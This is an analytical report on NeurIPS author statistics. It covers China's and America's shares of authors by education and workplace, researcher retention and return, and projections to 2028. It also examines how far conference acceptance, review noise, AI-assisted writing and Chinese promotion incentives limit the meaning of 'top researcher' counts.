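Each of these cases probably moves the Chinese share by only a point or so, and they partly cancel out. They matter much more for small groups. The Carnegie Endowment study found 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the American-origin researchers in China as having made "the opposite journey". The counts in Herald Economy imply that the sample included only about 42 of them. Some were presumably Chinese citizens who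 took a bachelor's degree in America and then went home. If half were, the ratio of Chinese researchers in America to actual Americans in China would be about 60 to one.

The measure is also a poor guide to the effects of immigration policy. MacroPolo estimated in 2020 that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers if it revoked the visas and immigration status of everyone from China. That figure covers everyone with a Chinese first degree, including people who have since become American citizens and no longer need a visa. It leaves out Chinese citizens who took their first degree in America.

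### Nine of the top ten universities

The Economist also ranked universities by how many NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degree there. Nine of the top ten are Chinese. Tsinghua accounts for 4% of authors and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%. MacroPolo already had Tsinghua ahead of every other university "by a wide margin" in 2019.

The Economist names only these two universities, so the one in tenth place is unidentified. It could be MIT, but the article calls MIT the leading American university without placing it in the top ten. It could also be a South Korean university. About 5.7% of the authors in Carnegie China's sample took their first degree in South Korea, and if one university had taught a fifth of them, it would have 1.1% of all authors and rank just above MIT.

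The ranking counts graduates, so it largely reflects the national totals. On rounded figures, Tsinghua accounts for about 8% of authors with a Chinese first degree, and MIT for about 8% of those with an American one. Tsinghua's share of all authors is 4% and MIT's is 1% because about four times as many authors took their first degree in China as in America. A Chinese university needs only 2% of authors with a Chinese first degree to match MIT's total.

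A country whose authors come from many universities can also do badly in such a ranking. Suppose two countries each trained 200 authors. If half of the first country's authors attended one university, that university has 100 and ranks high. If the second country's authors are spread evenly over 20 universities, each has ten and none comes near the top.

The lower places are also unstable. In a sample of almost 4,000 authors, 4% is about 160 people and 1% is about 40. Chance alone could easily move a count of 40 by a dozen in either direction, and by more if co-authors studied together. A university with 40 graduates in the sample and one with 30 could swap places in another sample. Tsinghua's lead over MIT is far too large to be chance, but the count of exactly nine Chinese universities in the top ten is much less certain.

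### Authors per graduate

Tsinghua is larger than MIT, which awarded 1,158 bachelor's degrees in the year to June 2025, according to MIT's *Common Data Set*. Dividing the 40 MIT graduates in The Economist's sample by that number gives 35 authors per 1,000 degrees. Tsinghua's rate would be higher than MIT's if it awarded fewer than about 4,600 bachelor's degrees a year.

The table uses 3,500 for Tsinghua, a round number chosen for illustration. Its national figures use the number of science and engineering bachelor's degrees awarded in 2020, which was about 1.7 million in China and 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma. That year suits this population well because a student who graduated in 2020 and went straight into a doctorate would have been in about the fifth year of it in 2025.

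| First degree from | Authors in The Economist's sample | Bachelor's degrees in a year | Authors per 1,000 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 40 | 1,158 | 35 |
| Tsinghua | 160 | 3,500 (assumed) | 46 |
| United States | 480 | 500,000 (science and engineering) | 1.0 |
| China | 2,040 | 1,700,000 (science and engineering) | 1.2 |

These rates are useful only for comparison. They do not give a graduate's chance of writing a NeurIPS paper, because the authors graduated over many years and The Economist sampled only some of them.

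On this assumption, Tsinghua's lead shrinks from fourfold to about 30%, and even that may be due to rounding. MIT's share, rounded to 1%, could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 17 to 52 authors per 1,000 degrees.

Subject mix also affects a university's rate. MIT's *Enrollment Statistics* lists 1,483 undergraduates in computing majors, 44% of those who have chosen a major. A university that also trains many lawyers and doctors will have a lower rate even if its computer scientists are just as likely to publish. A fair comparison would use only computing graduates at both universities.

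China has 4.3 times as many NeurIPS authors as the United States but 3.4 times as many science and engineering graduates, so it has about 25% more authors per graduate. The American share of authors has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the real rates could be almost equal. China also has about four times America's population, so the two countries train roughly the same number of authors per person.

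China has so many science graduates partly because of what its students choose to study. According to The Economist, about two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share. If Chinese students chose these subjects at the American rate, China would have about half as many such graduates, or about 1.7 times as many as America rather than 3.4 times.

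Graduate numbers fit the 2025 shares well, but they do not explain how quickly China's lead grew. In 2019 China had about one and a half times as many authors as the United States. That ratio almost tripled in six years, and the number of science graduates rarely changes that fast. A growing share of Chinese science graduates must have gone into AI research, or those already in the field must have become more likely to publish at NeurIPS.

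### Carnegie China ranks workplaces

Carnegie China's own ranking of institutions puts Peking University first, Tsinghua second and KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, third. Sources disagree about what it measures. The Carnegie Endowment study describes KAIST as third in "producing top AI talent", which sounds like a count of graduates. Stan describes the same list as a ranking of workplaces, and Herald Economy reports that it is based on authors' affiliations.

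The ranking is of workplaces, since Google, Microsoft and Meta all appear in the top ten for 2022 and none of them awards bachelor's degrees.

| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST |
| 4 | Stanford University | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon University | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford University |
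| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
| 9 | University of California, Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

The 2025 list has five Chinese institutions and four American ones, whereas The Economist's ranking by first degree includes at most one American university. Graduate schools account for much of the difference. MIT has 4,561 undergraduates and 7,255 graduate students, many of whom took their first degree elsewhere. A Tsinghua graduate doing a doctorate at MIT counts for Tsinghua in The Economist's ranking and for MIT in Carnegie China's.

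American institutions held eight of the top ten places in 2022, so their decline is large. Changes in a single institution's rank are harder to interpret. KAIST rose from 15th to third, but the 2022 sample had only about 3,150 authors, so 1% of it was about 30 people. A handful of people may have separated 15th place from tenth. Google's fall from first to seventh may be partly due to the new way of selecting authors, if company researchers fill in their OpenReview profiles less completely than students do.

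The order among the leading Chinese universities also varies by conference. In the ICLR analysis that The Star describes, the top four were Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking, in that order. At NeurIPS, Peking was first and Zhejiang was ninth.

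## Who stays in China, who leaves and who returns

The Economist reports that 68% of 2025 NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China worked there, up from 58% in 2022 and roughly a third in 2019. This retention rate is a share of all authors with a Chinese first degree, wherever they went afterwards. Someone who went from Tsinghua straight into a doctorate in Beijing counts as retained, and so does someone who came back after ten years in California.

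The Carnegie Endowment study's retention rates, 57% for 2022 and 69% for 2025, are almost the same as The Economist's, although it puts the share of authors who studied in China six points higher. Retention rates cover only authors who studied in China, so missing data on other authors affect them less than they affect that share.

| Where Chinese-educated authors work or study | 2019 | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Carnegie China |
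|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34% | 68% | 69% |
| United States | 56% | about 22% | about 21% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | about 10% | about 10% |

The 2019 column comes from MacroPolo. The American figures for 2025 are calculated from other results. For example, The Economist's data show that 32% of all authors work in the United States and 35% of those have a Chinese first degree, so this group is 11% of all authors, or 22% of the Chinese-educated ones. The share of Chinese-educated authors working in other countries has hardly changed since 2019, so China's gain came almost entirely from the United States.

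The return rate covers a smaller group, authors with a Chinese first degree and a graduate degree from abroad. The Economist found that 12% of them were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. Each share includes people who moved back in earlier years, so it doesn't measure the chance of returning in a given year.

The 12% baseline is uncertain because it represents only around 16 people. The 2019 sample had about 180 Chinese-educated authors, of whom perhaps 130 had studied abroad. MacroPolo (2019) found that in its smaller 2018 sample, 21% of the Chinese authors with American graduate training were at Chinese institutions, about twice the 10% it found a year later. The 2018 group had only about 36 people, so chance could explain the difference. The return rate has probably risen, but it may not have doubled.

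Returns also explain little of the rise in retention, most of which came from more Chinese graduates doing their doctorates at home. According to The Economist, three-fifths of researchers continued their studies in China by 2025, which presumably refers to those with a Chinese first degree. Of every 100 such authors, at most 40 took a graduate degree abroad. At the 2025 return rate of 28%, at most about 11 of them had come back, and the other 57 of the 68 in China had never left for a degree. If people who stayed for graduate school were as likely to be in China in 2019 as in 2025, about nine in 100 had returned by 2019 and 25 had never left. If the return rate had stayed at 12%, retention in 2025 would have been about 62% instead of 68%.

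### Origin and retention

Authors who work in China were either educated there or educated abroad before moving there. The first group is larger, and its share of all authors is China's origin share multiplied by its retention rate. That share was about 10% in 2019 (0.29 × 0.34) and about 35% in 2025 (0.51 × 0.68).

Holding each factor at its 2019 level shows how much the other contributed.

| Chinese-educated authors in China, as a share of all authors | Retention at 34% | Retention at 68% |
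|---|---|---|
| Origin at 29% | 10% (actual, 2019) | 20% |
| Origin at 51% | 17% | 35% (actual, 2025) |

Better retention alone would have doubled China's share to 20%, while the larger number of Chinese graduates alone would have raised it to 17%. Retention therefore mattered somewhat more, but neither change on its own would have produced half of the 25-point increase.

That ranking depends on The Economist's origin share of 51%. If the true share was 57%, as Carnegie China found, the two factors contributed about equally. The 2019 retention rate is also imprecise. Its margin of error would be about seven points in a simple random sample of 180 people, and clustering by paper makes it wider.

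Foreign-educated authors added about one percentage point to China's workplace share in 2019 and about two in 2025. By contrast, only about a third of the authors who work in the United States have an American first degree. The country retains 89% of authors with an American first degree, the highest rate in the Carnegie Endowment study, ahead of South Korea's 77% and Europe's 60%.

### More authors now work in China than in America

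Three counts for 2025 put China ahead by workplace.

| Count | China | United States | Authors in China for each one in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, all authors | 37% | 32% | 1.16 |
| The Economist, first authors | 2,152 (37.3%) | 1,810 (31.4%) | 1.19 |
| Carnegie China, all authors | 40.6% | 34.2% | 1.19 |

The decimals for Carnegie China are from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Both of Carnegie China's shares are higher than The Economist's because its sample has fewer people from other countries, but the ratio of China's share to America's is almost the same.

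The first-author count is the best evidence that China is ahead, because it has almost no sampling error and shows a Chinese lead of 342 papers. China's five-point lead among all authors in The Economist's analysis has a margin of error of about five points, so on its own it could be due to chance.

The Economist does not say whether its 37% for China and 32% for America come from its sample of almost 4,000 authors or from the first-author count. The sample is the more likely source. China's 37.3% of first authors matches, but America's 31.4% rounds to 31%, and both figures would round correctly only if the total number of papers were about 20 lower. Chinese-educated authors in China make up 35% of the sample, which leaves a plausible two percentage points for people who moved there from elsewhere.

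It is less clear how far America's share has fallen since 2022. Carnegie China reports a drop of 12 points, from 46.4% to 34.2%. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 share at 42%, which would make the drop eight points. Because the conference roughly doubled in size, the number of authors working in America still rose by about half on The Economist's figures, even if papers had no more authors than before.

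### America keeps most of those who came

Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-educated authors in the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost a little over 2% of the group a year. With a sample of 100, the true share that stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 93%.

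Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The ten who went to China included two founders of startups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Counting people gives little idea of how valuable someone like Yang is to either country.

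Other studies disagree on whether the strongest researchers are the ones who leave. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced people with American doctorates in science and engineering through their publications. Those who stayed in America for at least five years published slightly more, and patents cited their papers about 10% more often. But SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford University center on China's economy, reports that between 2003 and 2022 stronger Chinese scientists became more likely to return relative to weaker ones. Chemistry accounted for nearly all of that shift, so it may not apply to AI.

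Carnegie China's figures on movement between countries also show America's pull. The Carnegie Endowment study reports that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures are easy to misread because they give the balance of all moves since graduation, some of them decades old, rather than moves in 2025 alone. Of the 10,280 authors in the sample, 5,903 had a Chinese first degree and about 4,174 worked in China, which gives the net loss of 1,729.

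That balance has become less favorable to America. America's share of authors by workplace exceeded its share by origin by 26.6 percentage points in 2022 and by 20.9 points in 2025. China's share by workplace was 19.2 points below its share by origin in 2022 and 16.8 points below in 2025.

Carnegie China found 30 Chinese-educated researchers in America for every American-educated researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The 2022 ratio appears to depend on about ten American-educated people in China. If the sample had included 15, the ratio would have been about 31 to one, and there would have been almost no fall.

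Chinese-educated researchers still make up about 35% of authors at American institutions. Sources disagree on whether that share has risen since 2022. The article carried by WRAL TechWire gives 38% for 2022, which would mean a small decline, whereas Carnegie China reports a rise of four points to 36%, which implies 32% for 2022.

*China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, describes this as an increase in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States. That is a different quantity, and it fell from about 32% in 2022 to about 21% in 2025, according to Carnegie China's figures for Chinese-educated authors.

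### How the settled can stay while fewer arrive

Sheehan and Zhuang's 87% covers only people who had already moved to America by 2019. It excludes anyone who later finished a first degree in China and decided not to move to America. Retention in China can therefore rise quickly even if hardly anyone leaves America.

Suppose 1,000 Chinese-educated researchers have settled in America and about 2% leave each year. Suppose also that China produces 300 new researchers a year, and 60% of them go to America. A few years later, China produces 1,000 a year and only 20% go. America still loses about 20 of its settled researchers a year, and its new arrivals have risen from 180 to 200 a year. But the number of new researchers who stay in China has risen from 120 to 800 a year.

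Something similar seems to have happened at NeurIPS. Chinese-educated authors at American institutions fell from about 16% of all authors in 2019 to 11% in 2025, but their number rose at least two and a half times because the conference grew so much. The total number of Chinese-educated authors grew even faster, so America's share of them fell sharply.

If actual arrivals fall, the effects will take years to appear. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), warned that the effect of a shrinking pipeline "may ultimately be larger than the departures". Fewer doctoral students now would mean fewer postdoctoral researchers in five years and fewer professors after that.

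### Many authors have not yet chosen

Students are counted in the country where they study, so many of the authors counted as retained or lost have yet to look for a job. In the wider field, 47% of AI researchers in China and about 30% in the West are students. If the same shares hold for NeurIPS authors, then in every 100 authors, about 32 of the 68 retained in China and about ten of the 32 abroad are students.

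The students' next moves could raise or lower the retention rate. If 20% of those in China leave after graduating and 28% of those abroad return, retention falls from 68% to about 64%. If only 10% leave, it stays near 68%.

Some evidence suggests that leaving China after a Chinese doctorate is fairly common. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* covers 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of those with a Chinese doctorate, 79% are now in China. The Economist's figures imply that about 95% of authors who stayed for graduate school are there. The samples differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that The Economist includes people who are still studying.

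Tech Buzz China also concludes that researchers who go abroad tend to return seven to ten years after their doctorates. In its sample, 164 researchers finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 did in 2025, so most have not reached that point. More may return later, but the data compare different generations at one moment, and older researchers may have returned because of recruitment schemes or job openings that younger ones won't have.

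Departures from America are also spread over many years. Shvadron and colleagues found that about 10% of people of all nationalities with American science and engineering doctorates had left after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after 15. In AI, between 20% and 30% had left after 15 years. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up covered six years, so it may have missed some later departures, particularly among those who were students in 2019.

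### Visas, pay and recruitment

The 2025 results mostly reflect choices that people made before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Authors submitted their papers four months after the inauguration, and a student then in the fourth year of an American doctorate had arrived in 2021. IANS notes that recent visa limits and research cuts may not show in the data yet.

An older restriction could have had an effect. In 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's military-civil fusion policy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. 凤凰网 reports that Damien Ma has called for the restriction's repeal. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document ties to Chinese institutions. Stan reports that the administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265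 for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

China has made returning more attractive. Its Qiming Plan offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies had booths at NeurIPS 2025 to recruit graduates of American universities, according to KrASIA. China also wants to keep people from leaving, and since 15 September 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by those who breach its export controls.

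Accounts of pay conflict. Ma told The News International that pay in China's AI industry is "pretty comparable" with Silicon Valley's, but Times Higher Education reports that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large. Ma was referring to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which may pay far more than the average Chinese technology firm. Pay isn't the only consideration. Researchers who had moved back to China told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition.

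None of these studies separates the effect of American restrictions from that of better opportunities in China, and either would produce the same rise in retention.

### Two to one by 2028

The Economist projects that if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. It does not publish the calculation, but it probably extended its figures for first authors, which are its only figures going back a decade.

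Simple extrapolations from the workplace shares of all authors give a range of answers.

| Assumption for 2025 to 2028 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's shares change by as many points as in 2022–2025 | 46% | 22% | 2.1 |
| Carnegie China's shares change by as many points as in 2022–2025 | 54% | 22% | 2.5 |
| The ratio keeps growing, but slows as much as it did after 2022 | | | 1.5 |

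The estimate of 1.5 allows for a slowdown that has already begun. The number of authors in China for each one in America rose from 0.19 in 2019 to 0.67 in 2022 and 1.16 in 2025. It more than tripled in the first three years and grew by about 70% in the next three.

If other countries keep their 31% of authors, China would need about 46% and America 23% for China to have twice as many as America. With its origin share still at 51%, China would have to retain 86% of its graduates, nearly as high a share as America retains. If China's share of authors by origin and its retention rate instead rise as much as they did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach 55% and 78%, and about 45% of authors would work in China.

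America's share would also have to fall by nine points, and higher retention in China would account for only about three of them. The rest would have to come from authors working in America who studied there, in India, in Europe or elsewhere outside China. This group's share of the conference fell from about 26% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. If it fell by another fifth, America would have 25% overall and the ratio would be about 1.8.

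If nothing else changes, China's lead therefore looks more likely to be between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1 than to be larger. But many of the doctoral students who will publish at NeurIPS in 2028 chose where to study in 2025 and 2026, after the new American restrictions began. If those restrictions have kept many of them away from America, the lead could exceed 2 to 1.

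## What acceptance at NeurIPS selects for

The Economist's shares cover people with an accepted paper, and calling those people top researchers is a further inference. MacroPolo made it in 2023, reasoning that NeurIPS is so selective that its authors are "a good proxy for the top-tier (top ~20%)" of AI research talent. The Carnegie Endowment likewise mentions the acceptance rate of about 20% when it calls the sampled 2019 authors "top-tier".

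MacroPolo kept the phrase "most elite" for its top 2%, but in the press, Stan and The News International call everyone in Carnegie China's 2025 study "elite."

### A fifth of papers is not a fifth of people

The share of researchers who get a paper into NeurIPS can be quite different from the acceptance rate, which counts papers. In 2019 NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of the 6,614 papers submitted by 15,920 researchers. The accepted papers had just under four authors each, or about 5,500 names in total. If each name had been a different person, 35% of the researchers who submitted would have had a paper accepted. Some names appeared many times (Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, had 12 papers, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview*), so the real share was probably between a quarter and a third.

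The calculation leaves out people who never submit. The 25,677 NeurIPS authors in 2025 would be the top 20% of AI researchers only if the world had about 128,000 AI researchers and NeurIPS had selected the best of them.

Submitting often also helps. Suppose every paper has a 25% chance, whoever wrote it, and that decisions on different papers are independent.

| Papers submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance |
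|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 90% |

If 100 researchers submit one paper each and 100 equally good ones submit four each, about 25 of the first group and 68 of the second will become NeurIPS authors. The prolific researchers will then make up 73% of the "top tier" without being any better.

Very prolific authors can even have a below-average acceptance rate and still get a paper accepted. ICLR has capped submissions to its 2027 conference at 20 per author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than that the year before, and many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's average. But someone who submitted 20 papers, each with half the usual chance of acceptance, would still have a 93% chance of getting at least one accepted.

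### The same label for a much larger group

NeurIPS has accepted between 20% and 25% of submissions in each year of the series, so the "top 20%" label has stayed in use while the number of papers nearly quadrupled.

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Rate if NeurIPS had still accepted 1,428 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,614 | 1,428 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 25.6% | 13.7% |
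| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | 6.6% |

Author lists also grew, from just under four names per paper to about 6.7 in MacroPolo's and The Economist's samples. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* shows a similar trend in AI journal articles and other indexed work since 1990. With more papers and longer lists, the 2025 main track had about 35,000 author names, over six times as many as in 2019. The number of distinct authors probably grew five- or sixfold.

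This doesn't prove that standards fell. If the whole field also grew five- or sixfold, so did its best fifth. But the acceptance rate can't show whether that happened, because if the chairs accept a quarter of submissions, the rate is 25% whether the field is full of excellent researchers or beginners.

### Three authors or fifteen

How an analyst divides credit for a paper matters more when author lists are longer. Whole counting gives each author a full point, whereas MacroPolo's ranking of institutions uses fractional counting, which splits one point among a paper's authors.

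One hypothetical paper has three authors, all with American first degrees. Another has 15, of whom 12 studied in China and three in the United States.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 12 of 18 authors (67%) | 6 of 18 authors (33%) |
| Fractional counting | 0.8 of 2 papers (40%) | 1.2 of 2 papers (60%) |

China leads by two to one under whole counting but trails under fractional counting. Whole counting suits questions about how many people a country has trained. Fractional counting is better for comparing research output, although it assumes that the fifteenth author did as much as the first.

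The rule seems to matter little for workplaces in 2025. Counting only first authors gives every paper equal weight, and in The Economist's figures China has 37.3% of first authors and 37% of all authors. The 51% can't be checked this way because the magazine didn't publish first authors' education.

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) counted affiliations on every accepted paper, so it can include one person with two employers in two countries' totals.

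### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. The committees didn't know a second copy existed.

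*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the paper counts for 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the actual and random disagreement rates for 2014 and all the 2021 figures.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
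| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again. Rejections were more stable. In 2021, only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other. Many disagreements were also mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs responsible about papers that had split the committees, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers.

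The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Each committee rejected 13 of the papers on the other's list.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

score = *fᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

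where *fᵢ* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *bⱼ* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *eᵢⱼ* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After they removed differences in generosity, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for half of the variation.

They then checked how often other researchers had cited the papers in the following seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of the same size). Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. By this standard, the 2014 reviewers could recognise weak papers but couldn't rank the good ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the field should rely less on top-conference papers when judging individual researchers. The "top 20%" label is a judgement of researchers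 based on those papers.

More recent evidence is indirect. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a statistical model to 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulated a second committee for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, and about a third of the papers accepted in 2025 would have been rejected the second time. Huang found no reliable trend over the nine years. The model probably underestimates disagreement. With four reviewers per paper, it predicts 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

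*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports data from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Does random error help any country?

Given results like these, "elite" is too strong a word for someone with one accepted paper. Many people just outside the group are as good as many inside it. But a paper from Beijing is as likely to get an unlucky draw of reviewers as one from Boston, so random error doesn't by itself favour either country.

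It does, however, move each country's share of accepted papers towards its share of submissions. Suppose country A submits 700 papers, of which 140 are strong, and country B submits 300, of which 110 are strong. The conference has room for 250. Perfect reviewers would accept only the strong papers, giving A 56% of the places. If reviewers instead recognise only half of the strong papers and fill the other places at random from the weaker ones, A's share rises to 65% because it submitted more papers.

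If a quarter of each country's papers were strong, A would get 70% of the places with or without the error. Nobody outside the conference can tell which case better fits China and the United States, because rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to publish them. Paper Copilot lists only 251 of the more than 16,000 papers rejected in 2025.

Reviewer bias is a separate problem. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, in which reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions. NeurIPS hides the names but lets authors post the paper online under their names during review, so some reviewers will know whose work they are judging. If that affects national shares, it probably helps countries with long-established laboratories, which would work against China's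 rising share.

### The top-rated papers of 2025

Until 2022 the United States did much better among orals than among accepted papers as a whole. Although the group was small, this advantage was probably real, since random error tends to make the orals resemble the other accepted papers.

It is unclear whether this was still true in 2025. The Economist and Praas and colleagues both pooled orals and spotlights with posters, although Praas and colleagues had concentrated on the top-rated papers in their analysis of the previous year's conference. Sorting the about 760 orals and spotlights by the first author's workplace would take little effort, since every paper lists its authors' institutions.

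The award papers are too few to be conclusive, but they show no Chinese dominance. In 2025 NeurIPS named four best papers and three runners-up. Teams in China led two of the seven, one at Qwen, which builds Alibaba's AI models, and one at Tsinghua University. The other three best papers came from Princeton, the University of Washington and a group in Paris. If awards had matched China's 37% share of first authors, teams in China would have led two or three.

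Counting authors instead of papers makes China look stronger. The two Chinese-led papers are 29% of the papers on the award list, but they have 21 of its 46 author names, or 46%. A few of those authors work abroad.

Some coverage goes beyond the evidence. 凤凰网 asserts in a headline that the strongest papers all come from China too, but the example in its article is ResNet, which dates from 2015.

### Papers that AI helped to write

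Acceptance used to be fairly good evidence that at least one author understood the paper, but AI has weakened that evidence. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". STOC now requires a video of an author explaining the paper and limits each author to five submissions. Its public list still has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

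The main track's 2026 rules allow authors to use any tool to prepare and write a paper (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must make sure that the whole paper is correct and original, and they can't name an AI as an author. They have to describe AI's role only if it is an important or unusual part of the method.

The position-paper track is stricter and requires people to write most of the text. Its chairs ran submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. In samples from the datasets track, Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 5.6% of papers in 2025 and in 43.7% in 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs didn't publish figures for the main track, but the jump suggests that AI-written text was still uncommon in most of the papers used to calculate the 51%.

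However, some reviewers were already using AI. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) covers 22,196 reviews from NeurIPS 2025 and finds that reviews written with AI help were more favorable to AI-aided papers than to human-written ones, by a relative 0.18 points. That could slightly help countries whose authors use AI more, for example to write in a second language.

The larger effect will be on the number of submissions. ICLR received 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's committee. If submissions to NeurIPS grew as fast and it kept accepting a quarter of them, its "top 20%" could triple in size even if the field gained no able researchers.

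### When the trend can be trusted

The best defence of the NeurIPS figures is that they compare the same conference over time. If acceptance overstates one country's strength by the same proportion every year, the figures will still show the correct direction of change, even though that country's share is too high. The trend also does not depend on MacroPolo's sampling. Paper Copilot counted 0.24 Chinese affiliations for each American one in 2019 and 1.33 in 2025, a rise about as steep as the one in the sampled data.

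The defence fails if something other than ability changes faster in one country than in another. Suppose two countries each have 100 equally good researchers who submit one paper each, so each country has half of the authors. If everyone in the first country starts submitting two papers, its share rises to 64%, though nobody has become a better researcher.

More submissions per person can't plausibly explain the whole rise from 29% to 51%. If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, Chinese-educated researchers would have had to go from one submission each to about three and a half while everyone else stayed at one. By 2025 they would have had more accepted papers each than other authors, but they more likely had fewer.

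Smaller changes are harder to interpret. The Economist's series rose four points after 2022, while the conference doubled in size, and a modest difference in how quickly each country's researchers increased their submissions could explain the rise. Comparing 2025 with later conferences will be even harder if AI increases submissions more in some countries than in others.

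## Who has reason to publish at NeurIPS and who does not

The Economist gave two reasons for caution about its NeurIPS figures. Chinese academics need papers at top conferences to win promotion, which may raise China's share. American frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now publish less of their research, while Chinese firms release both models and papers. This difference may lower America's share.

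### The list behind Chinese promotions

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society for Chinese computer scientists, sorts international conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. It issued one version of the list just to record changes in venues' names (CCF, 2024). The seventh edition dates from March 2026, according to a page on a personal website, NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)*.

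*CCF评级AI方向整理*, an undated copy of the AI rankings, lists seven conferences in class A, 14 in B and 22 in C. NeurIPS is in class A, along with ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the general AI conference AAAI and three conferences on language or computer vision.

The Federation only recommends venues, but universities attach rewards to its classes. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, describes the classes as directly tied to promotion and performance reviews. The computing college at China University of Petroleum (2025) gives its researchers a table of submission deadlines sorted by class and notes that the Federation's document determines each conference's level. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) has a similar table on its page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*.

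Funders also reward papers at particular venues. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, asks applicants for its projects to submit "representative achievements", the work on which they want to be judged. Until March 2026, applicants could include NeurIPS papers among these achievements.

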